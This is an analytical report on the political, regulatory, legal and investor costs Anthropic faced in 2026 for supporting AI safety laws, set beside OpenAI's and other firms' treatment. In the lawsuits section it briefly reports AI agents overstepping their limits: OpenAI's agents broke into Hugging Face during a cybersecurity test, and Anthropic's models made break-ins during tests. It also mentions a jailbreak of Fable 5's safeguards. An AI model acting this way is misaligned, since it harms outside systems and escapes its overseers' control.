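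Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, assign staff to work with them, and set aside computing power for their research. DW reports that, according to Lutnick's letter, the company agreed to look for and address security risks. None of the commitments Anthropic published concerned state laws or its lobbying. This was a good opportunity for officials to make the company drop its support for regulation, if they had wanted to. But in the same announcement, Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

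The simplest explanation is that Amazon's report caused the order and mistrust made it harsher. Amazon's researchers would have found the jailbreak regardless of what Anthropic had said about SB 53, but some of the mistrust stemmed from Anthropic's advocacy. Herrera and Nolan begin their history of the quarrel with Sacks's attack in October 2025, though they give more weight to the Pentagon dispute and the widening access to Mythos.

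### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick began to relax the controls, OpenAI announced that it would offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was doing this at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". According to TechSpot (2026), the request followed concerns in the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government responded to them.

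The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not specify them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

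This is good evidence for the security explanation. After the order against Anthropic, an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later, the government held back one made by OpenAI, a company it liked better. On one test of hacking ability, OpenAI rated its best GPT-5.6 model as competitive with Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic announced in April.

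But OpenAI had an easier time. The government asked it to delay the full release of its model, while it threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties. OpenAI agreed before launch, so it waited 13 days for a full release and did not have to take a product away from paying customers. Anthropic had to withdraw a model that it said hundreds of millions of people could use.

OpenAI's cooperation explains part of the difference. OpenAI also had the advantage of having just seen what happened when Anthropic refused a similar request. One person told Axios that after the order, companies would "not screw with the White House". Nobody knows whether officials would have issued an equally severe order if OpenAI had refused, so we can't tell from these two cases how much Anthropic's reputation in Washington mattered.

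The government described its powers differently for different companies. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models that ruled out mandatory licences. Sacks secured this limit because he thought licensing would lead to regulatory capture, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Ten days after the order, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence. In July a White House official said about OpenAI that "no such permission is required or granted" for a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

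Without published criteria, a company can't show that officials have treated it worse than a rival. On 18 June, a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration to explain the restrictions and to say whether Anthropic's competitors should expect the same, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). Anthropic had made a related complaint on the night of the shutdown, saying that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A company that supports regulation could reasonably object to the order because it did not come from such a process.

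### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, investigated Anthropic and OpenAI together. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, when both companies faced questions about security incidents they had not previously disclosed. By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed both companies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on the incidents, the companies' safeguards and their privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

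The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices even without a law about AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

The rule on deception lets the FTC investigate whether a company's claims to customers about its model's safety or its own procedures are true. A company that makes such claims is easier to accuse of deception than one that makes none. But all the large developers publish safety policies, and SB 53 now requires them to, so Anthropic's endorsement did not make it unusually vulnerable.

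On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its share sale to investors, the FTC demanded that the company's executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies had received similar demands. OpenAI had faced similarly awkward timing in June, when several states subpoenaed it over the safety of ChatGPT's users while it was preparing its own share sale (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

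In September 2025, three days after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The seven included OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not Anthropic. Anthropic was probably left out because it requires its users to be adults, so its omission is only weak evidence that the FTC had no grudge against it. The 2026 inquiry is better evidence, because security incidents are an obvious reason to investigate both companies, and they did not both support SB 53.

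### The antitrust suit and Amodei's request for a waiver

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

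The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, for example by fixing prices or producing less. A court could treat a pact among AI companies to delay better models as an agreement to limit output or quality. Subscribers would keep paying the same monthly fee for a product that improved more slowly than under competition.

Under US antitrust law, a good motive is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had barred its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this justification because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and leaves exceptions to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down would rely on a similar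 argument, that competition between them leads to unsafe models.

The subscribers will have trouble proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour by competitors is not enough and that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Four executives can reach the same opinion separately, and calling for a slowdown is different from agreeing to one.

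The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases of 1961 and 1965, protects competitors from antitrust liability when they lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. All the frontier developers could have endorsed SB 53 jointly under this doctrine. It would not protect an agreement among them to delay new models until Congress acted. Companies that want the whole industry to slow down are therefore safer asking for regulation than making a private deal.

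Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. The competitive pressure that Anthropic had cited when it endorsed SB 53 also makes each company reluctant to slow down alone. To make a joint commitment credible, companies might have to discuss release dates, training plans and computing budgets, and coordinating on these carries a serious legal risk for competitors. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver, which is true of some of it. After the Fable shutdown, for example, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Such a scale does not require anyone to delay a product, so it carries much less legal risk than an agreement on when to release models.

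Even if federal officials promised not to prosecute, customers could still sue the companies. Customers who win receive three times their losses, and the court can make any one member of the conspiracy pay the full amount. If ten million subscribers had each lost $20, for example, one company might owe $600 million. Congress can remove this risk by law, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI but welcomed guidance from regulators.

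The subscribers' suit concerns the companies' policy positions more directly than the export controls or the FTC inquiry do. But the subscribers objected to support for a slowdown, not to SB 53, and three of the four companies they sued had never endorsed that bill. They also had to allege that the companies acted together. A company that departs from its competitors' position alone has no one to conspire with, so Anthropic's position in September 2025 exposed it to much less antitrust risk than the companies' support for a slowdown did a year later.

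### Suits for too little caution

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, two months after the subscribers accused the companies of wanting to slow down. The nonprofits want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

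The nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Executives who speak frankly about the danger therefore give plaintiffs something to quote. But silence would not necessarily have helped. The nonprofits also sued Meta, which was not a defendant in the subscribers' suit.

Four days later California sued OpenAI because the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models during tests, but California's suit did not target it. The attack on Hugging Face was much larger and involved hundreds of agents acting together, so the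 difference in treatment is not evidence that endorsing SB 53 protected Anthropic.

By the end of November, OpenAI had faced a delayed release, a subpoena from several states, the FTC inquiry and three lawsuits. Anthropic had faced the FTC inquiry, two of the same lawsuits and the export controls, which applied to it alone.

| Measure (2026) | Who began it | Companies it hit | Does support for regulation explain it? |
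|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department, after Amazon's warning | Anthropic | Probably not, though older quarrels may have made the order harsher |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June–July | White House offices | OpenAI | No |
| Subpoena over ChatGPT users' safety, June | Several states | OpenAI | No |
| Consumer protection inquiry, reported in September | FTC | Anthropic and OpenAI; people at other AI companies also received demands to testify | Probably not; security incidents are a better explanation |
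| Antitrust suit, September | Chatbot subscribers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI | Partly; it concerns support for a slowdown, not for SB 53 |
| Suit to halt frontier development, November | Public Citizen and other nonprofits | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI division | No, though the plaintiffs quote leaders' warnings |
| Suit over the Hugging Face attack, November | California | OpenAI | No |

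## Investors, business partners and campaign money

There is little evidence that private investors punished Anthropic for supporting regulation. One fund with ties to the president's family refused to invest and cited that support as its reason. Other investors pressed the company to settle with the Pentagon, but that dispute was about military contracts. The company's value roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026. Regulation was a more direct issue in campaign funding. Technology investors and executives funded a group that opposed candidates who wanted stricter AI laws, and Anthropic helped fund a rival group.

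### How investors and partners can impose a cost

Investors can refuse to buy a company's shares because they dislike its politics or because they expect the government to act against it. Existing shareholders can privately press managers to settle a dispute, and business partners can avoid defending the company in public or build their products on a rival's model.

Investors can also demand a lower price, but outsiders would struggle to detect the discount. Suppose investors value a company at $400 billion and then decide there is a 5% chance that a hostile government will halve its value. They should value the company 2.5% lower, at $390 billion. AI companies' valuations changed so quickly in 2026 that nobody could have picked out a difference of that size.

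### The fund that refused

The clearest case is 1789 Capital, a conservative venture capital firm whose partners include Donald Trump Jr. According to NYU Stern's *The Cost of Conscience*, it declined to join the $30 billion funding round that Anthropic completed in February 2026, citing the company's advocacy for AI regulation. Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon had already begun, but the firm made its decision before the government banned the company.

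Regulation may not have been 1789's only reason, since a firm with its politics could also have shared the White House's partisan complaints about Anthropic.

The refusal did Anthropic little harm. The company still raised its $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion. By May, 1789 Capital managed $3.5 billion, up from $200 million a year earlier, according to Asia Business Daily's *1789 Capital Scales Up 17-Fold with Trump Jr*. Even that entire sum would have been less than an eighth of the round. No similar refusal is publicly known, though a snub from a firm so close to the president might have frightened other investors away.

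### Pressure to settle with the Pentagon

Investors became much more worried after Hegseth's announcement of 27 February. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* gave the most alarming figure, the $60 billion that more than 200 venture capital investors had put into Anthropic, about half of it in the previous month. They would have lost all of it only if the company had collapsed, so the figure is the amount exposed, not an estimate of the likely loss.

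Hegseth's threat to suppliers briefly made Anthropic's collapse imaginable because, taken literally, it covered Nvidia. Axios pointed out that Nvidia does business with the military and also sells Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. The danger receded once the government conceded in court that the threat had no legal effect.

In the first week of March, Amodei discussed the dispute with several large investors and partners, including Andy Jassy of Amazon. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, talked to other investors about possible solutions, and some investors approached their own contacts in the administration, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). The investors mainly wanted to prevent a ban covering every Pentagon contractor, because sales to businesses made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Some were frustrated that Amodei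 had antagonised officials instead of cultivating them, and one person told Reuters, "It's an ego and diplomacy problem."

The investors applied fairly gentle pressure, repeating their support for the company while urging it to find a solution. Some also thought that Amodei could no longer back down without alienating employees and customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance.

Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but was disappointed that Anthropic and the Pentagon were airing national security matters in public. He expected little harm from losing "really just one contract", worth about 1% of annual revenue. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital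 thought the dispute would be a "net positive" because of the supporters it had won. One of the six had recently sold their stake, but Mathews does not say why.

None of the complaints Reuters and Mathews reported concerned SB 53, partly because people who strongly disliked Anthropic's views were unlikely to have bought its shares. Its founders had left OpenAI in 2021 to build safer AI, and many early investors had ties to effective altruism. Some investors also value the company's openness. ImpactAlpha's *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha* quotes Chris Jurgens of Omidyar Network, an investor with social aims, praising Anthropic's transparency about its models and their economic effects. A company without this history might face more shareholder resistance if it endorsed a bill its industry opposed.

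### Business partners

Amazon CEO Andy Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Amazon, Anthropic's most powerful partner, had invested in the company, which was also the largest user of Amazon's AI chips. Other backers kept quiet too, though not always because they had deserted the company. One feared that speaking up would inflame the dispute, and another told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked for silence.

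These companies could object more safely through a trade group. On 4 March the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, wrote a letter saying it was "concerned" about the possible use of a supply chain risk designation in a procurement dispute. The letter did not name Anthropic. Google had similarly relied on a trade group over SB 53. OpenAI was bolder, perhaps because it had just signed its own Pentagon deal. Connie LaRossa, who works on national security policy at OpenAI, said publicly that the company was trying to get the designation removed.

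Some partners also faced losses. Figma, a design software company, had built AI features on Claude for products it sold to federal agencies. In May it warned investors that the designation might harm its ability to sell to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Such a partner has a good commercial reason to find a second supplier, whatever it thinks of AI laws.

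Amazon did Anthropic more harm than any other partner when it told officials in June about the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, but it said its concern was security.

### The warnings in the S-1

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June, eleven days before the export controls, and made the document public on 26 October. In it, Anthropic told investors that its dealings with policymakers and its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic referred to criticism from "influential political figures" but, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, did not name Trump or his administration.

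Anthropic warned that particular government bodies might target it "disproportionately or selectively" with investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions or visa actions against its staff (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). It also warned that officials might treat it worse in government contracts. The visa warning matters because the company competes for scarce researchers. Between the fiscal years 2021 and 2026, the government approved 219 Anthropic workers for H-1B visas, which allow employers to hire skilled foreigners temporarily. Rahman reports no visa action against the company so far.

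Selective enforcement means applying a valid rule to one company but not to others that have done the same thing. To make this allegation, a company needs to point to a comparable rival that was spared. OpenAI's delayed release makes that hard for Anthropic to do over the June export controls.

In the S-1, Anthropic wrote that its positions "have attracted" criticism and that its advocacy had already drawn "heightened scrutiny", but said only that officials "could" single it out. The difference matters legally because American courts have held that a company may mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical after the harm has occurred. The wording is cautious, given that Anthropic was arguing in court that the government had punished it for its speech, although it described that litigation elsewhere in the filing.

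In one of the passages Lansing quotes, Anthropic wrote that regulators had used its disclosures to impose closer scrutiny or stricter requirements on it than on less transparent competitors. By this account, publishing test results can put a company at a disadvantage even if it never endorses a bill. SB 53 should reduce that disadvantage by binding Anthropic's large rivals too, so Anthropic had a selfish reason to support it.

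Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep contributing to political groups and advocating regulation. Ten days before the S-1 became public, Politico reported that the company's representatives were promoting their own safety bill in Congress. According to Lansing, the bill would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

### Why a listed risk is not a measured loss

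Every company that sells shares to the US public must describe the main risks to its business. If it leaves out something important and the shares fall, buyers can sue it under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that it meant to deceive them. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection for their forecasts but excluded initial public offerings, so a company selling shares to the public for the first time depends heavily on its warnings. Omitting a warning could cost it billions of dollars, so it has reason to add a few sentences even about risks that may prove unimportant.

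Lawyers respond by listing almost every possible risk. Anthropic's risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A warning that something "could" happen gives investors neither a probability nor an amount, so listing political backlash as a risk does not show that it was likely or expensive.

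Companies also routinely warn investors that policy changes may hurt them, and government contractors do so especially often, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) pointed out in early October. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) compares Anthropic's warning with a passage about government relationships in the filing of SpaceX, Trump donor Elon Musk's company.

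Anthropic's version is less routine because it attributes the risk to the company's own opinions, which is some evidence that its lawyers found the link between advocacy and official hostility plausible. The most concrete commercial warning concerned the company's dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might postpone purchases, cancel them or demand extra contractual protection. Anthropic executives had said in sworn statements in March that some of this was already happening.

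The need to attract shareholders may have had a subtler effect on what Anthropic said about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. Mills, by contrast, called the filing's risk factors the wildest in history. They were judging the filing by different standards. Mowshowitz compared it with Anthropic's earlier statements, which were less guarded.

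### What investors paid

Investors bought the shares eagerly despite these warnings. On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Its planned range was $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The shares opened on the Nasdaq the next day at $111.50 and had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon, after the company's value briefly exceeded $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous public offering.

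These prices could still reflect a political discount, since investors might have paid even more for a company on good terms with Washington. Dividing each valuation by annualised revenue at the time provides a rough check.

| Date (2026) | Political situation | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Contract dispute under way, no ban yet | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
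| May | Section 4713 designation in force | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November | D.C. Circuit had upheld that designation | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | 22 |

The November revenue figure is four times third-quarter revenue. The ratio of valuation to revenue fell after the ban, which could mean that investors had begun to demand a discount. But the ratio usually falls as a company grows, because less of its growth lies ahead. It also depends heavily on the date of the revenue figure. Annualised revenue had reached $19 billion by early March, and the February valuation is only 20 times that amount. The figures do not rule out a discount, but they give no sign of a large one.

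Some analysts thought investors should have expected trouble with any leading AI company. David Linthicum, who follows the cloud computing industry, told Fortune (2026) after the Fable shutdown that a product powerful enough to scare people would naturally interest the government. On this view, the risk comes from what the models can do, and a company could not avoid it by keeping quiet about regulation.

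Anthropic was also well placed to withstand pressure from investors. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the public offering and still had $131 billion of it, so it could do without any single backer. The founders hold a special class of share that should leave them largely in control, so unhappy shareholders can sell but would find it hard to change the company's politics. A smaller company that needed to raise money every year would be much more vulnerable to investor pressure.

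### Customers, recruits and California

Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rahman. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Together, these figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so the company grew fastest just after the Pentagon excluded it. Mowshowitz blames the later slowdown on unpopular models, an impressive rival from OpenAI and Fable's rules on retaining customers' data, all commercial problems.

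In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Businesses presumably compared the products, since most have no reason to choose a programming tool based on its maker's views on SB 53.

Consumers did respond to politics. In the days after the ban, Claude became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Android's stores, and on 2 March Anthropic gained more new users than on any previous day. Supporters chalked messages of thanks outside its offices. Some of its investors believed the stance had also attracted employees, but this was their impression and not based on a count of recruits.

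These gains came from refusing the Pentagon's terms. If the exclusion did not result from endorsing SB 53, neither did the customers it brought.

California, whose law Anthropic had endorsed, also agreed to use the company's models. No public evidence links the agreement to the endorsement, and a state can have ordinary reasons to buy a leading product. But the agreement shows that Anthropic could still get some government work despite hostility in Washington.

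### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had criticised SB 53, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, also names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity as donors.

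The network already existed when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, so the endorsement cannot have led to its creation. It also spends against candidates, not companies. Anthropic suffers indirectly if legislators who share its views lose their seats, or if others become afraid to sponsor bills it supports.

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, an advocacy group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Leading the Future then planned to spend $125 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Like Leading the Future, the wider Public First network has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

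Anthropic chose to spend this $20 million, so it is better understood as spending to defend a position than as a political cost in the strict sense. A company that endorses a bill has an interest in who sits in the legislature, and its opponents can raise the cost of protecting that interest by spending more themselves. The sum was about half a day's revenue for Anthropic at the time, but a startup could not have paid it.

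Anthropic also spent more on lobbyists, as the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* describes. The company needed lobbyists for several reasons during that clash, so only part of the extra spending can have been for AI safety laws. Supporters of regulation also did not spend more than its opponents. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave two and a half times the amount of Anthropic's February gift.

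### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

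Leading the Future could tell other legislators that it had helped to defeat Bores, the author of an AI safety law. But the nomination went to another candidate who wanted AI safety rules, so the group's preferred policy did not win. The AI networks spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, so the industry outspending his allies does not explain his loss. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million in AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races over the whole cycle. The two networks' combined $23 million was more than a quarter of that total.

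### The midterm results

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest effort in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the cycle. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

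Public First had an interest in saying so, and most of the Republicans supported by either network lost. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the results to voters rejecting Trump's agenda, which the war with Iran and rising costs had undermined. Many Republicans in close races would have lost whatever the AI networks did. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but someone can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills without having an opinion about frontier safety laws.

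The results suggest that Leading the Future's money was less of a threat than it had seemed in 2025. A month before the election, even Sam Altman, whose company's president was one of the group's main donors, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the election changed less for Anthropic than the scale of the Democratic victory implies, because the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House had taken the measures that hurt the company, and Trump still controlled all three.

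### Whether the gift drew new attacks

Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology fifteen days after the company announced its gift to Public First. But the complaints in Emil Michael's memo did not include campaign money, and the published passages of Amodei's leaked memo do not mention the gift.

The gift made Anthropic easier to attack. Critics who already accused it of regulatory capture could now add that it was paying to elect the people who would write the rules. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, since its S-1 lists political contributions among the activities that might provoke a backlash.

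Anthropic still had access to the president. Trump mocked Amodei online in September 2026, but Amodei attended a White House summit for AI executives that same month. According to Lansing, the two men had a private dinner before the summit and reportedly discussed AI regulation.

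## Whether the costs discourage other AI companies

Anthropic prospered despite its disputes with the federal government, but a rival deciding whether to support safety regulation too has to guess how officials would respond next time. Endorsing a bill makes sense for a company if the benefit exceeds the probability of punishment multiplied by the resulting loss.

In a hypothetical case, a law would be worth $500 million to a company, and the company's endorsement would make the law ten percentage points more likely to pass. The endorsement is then worth $50 million to the company. If a hostile government could cost the company $2 billion, the expected loss exceeds $50 million once the company believes the chance of punishment is above 2.5%, which is enough to keep it silent. Officials would therefore not have to punish companies often to discourage endorsements.

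The company should count only the extra risk that endorsing creates. If officials would restrict its next model whatever it said about state laws, staying quiet won't protect it. Its estimate also depends on why it thinks Anthropic suffered. An executive who blames the Pentagon contract might estimate that endorsing a bill adds a 1% risk, an expected loss of $20 million, and endorse it. One who blames SB 53 might estimate 5%, or $100 million, and stay quiet.

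Large federal contracts should make a company more cautious because it has more to lose. If supporting regulation were worth $50 million to a company that risked losing $200 million, it would stay silent only if it thought punishment was more than 25% likely. If it risked losing $10 billion, it would stay silent at any likelihood above 0.5%. Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing to federal agencies, so they should be more cautious than Meta, which makes its money from advertising. So should xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, a company that launches satellites for the Pentagon. But investigations and export controls can still hurt Meta, as they can any company without government contracts.

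Companies should also find it easier to follow than to lead. If there is a 5% chance that officials will make an example of one endorser, a company that endorses alone has an expected loss of $100 million. If three similar companies endorse together, each has an expected loss of about $33 million, which is less than the $50 million benefit. All three might still stay silent, each waiting for the others. This calculation overstates the case for joint action, because a third endorsement probably helps a bill less than the first.

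### The companies' positions from 2024 to 2026

The table leaves out SB 53, on which OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI took no formal position in 2025. The rows in bold mark the two main actions against Anthropic. A dash means the company has no documented position, though it may have held one.

| Date | Bill or event | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047, California | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk supported it |
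| 2025 | Federal override of state AI laws | Supported | Called for federal leadership | — | Supported | — |
| **October 2025** | **White House officials attack Anthropic** | | | | | |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act becomes law, New York | Supported, by its own later account | — | — | — | — |
| **February 2026** | **Pentagon excludes Anthropic** | | | | | |
| April 2026 | SB 3444, Illinois (liability shield) | Supported | — | — | — | — |
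| May 2026 | SB 315, Illinois (safety audits) | Supported | — | — | — | — |
| July 2026 | Great American AI Act, federal draft | Praised many provisions | — | — | — | — |
| July 2026 | Letter against restricting open-weight models | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | SpaceX signed |
| August 2026 | Stronger version of SB 53 | Asked for it | — | — | — | — |
| September 2026 | Four further California bills | Endorsed all four | — | — | — | — |
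| September 2026 | Slower AI development | Altman in favour | Hassabis in favour | — | — | Musk in favour |

Microsoft, Google and Meta were among the companies that opposed SB 1047 and sent lawmakers long letters about it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

OpenAI changed its position more than any of the others, and most of the change came after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. In 2025 OpenAI wanted federal law to override state AI laws. In July 2026 its head of global affairs praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called this "reverse federalism", in which states adopt matching rules until Congress turns them into a national standard. OpenAI still wanted a single set of national rules but had accepted that the states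 might write them first.

OpenAI now also overstates its past support for SB 53. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, listed it among the laws that the company "has supported". Before the bill passed, OpenAI had asked the governor to let companies comply through other schemes, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that it lobbied against the bill. OpenAI would be unlikely to exaggerate its support a year later if it thought that backing the law was politically dangerous.

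Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have no documented endorsement of any state safety bill in 2026. When the Illinois House passed SB 315, Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately answer NBC News's requests for comment, according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lists Google, Apple and Amazon as partners, asked legislators to reject the bill, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

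A company can also lobby privately while staying silent in public. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a requirement for outside audits. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the requirement disappeared after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". A company that helped weaken a bill this way could look neutral in the table.

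### Courting the administration

Most of OpenAI's and Google's efforts to please the administration had little to do with safety bills. Kahn writes that several technology executives had reason to worry when Trump won the 2024 election, above all Mark Zuckerberg, who had suspended Trump from Meta's platforms in 2021. They had this motive many months before officials attacked Anthropic, so Anthropic's example cannot have been the original cause of their flattery. The flattery still shows how much they valued the government's goodwill, which suggests that they thought they could lose a lot without it.

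The timing of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement is more suggestive, because the company announced it within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, under the slogan "We Will Not Be Divided". Meanwhile, both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

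Fear could explain OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, but so could ordinary competition, since the Pentagon still needed AI models after excluding Anthropic. The agreement concerned limits on military use and did not commit OpenAI to any position on legislation. Less than three months later, OpenAI testified in favour of SB 315. The agreement may have made testifying safer, because officials would find it harder to portray a cooperative supplier as an enemy.

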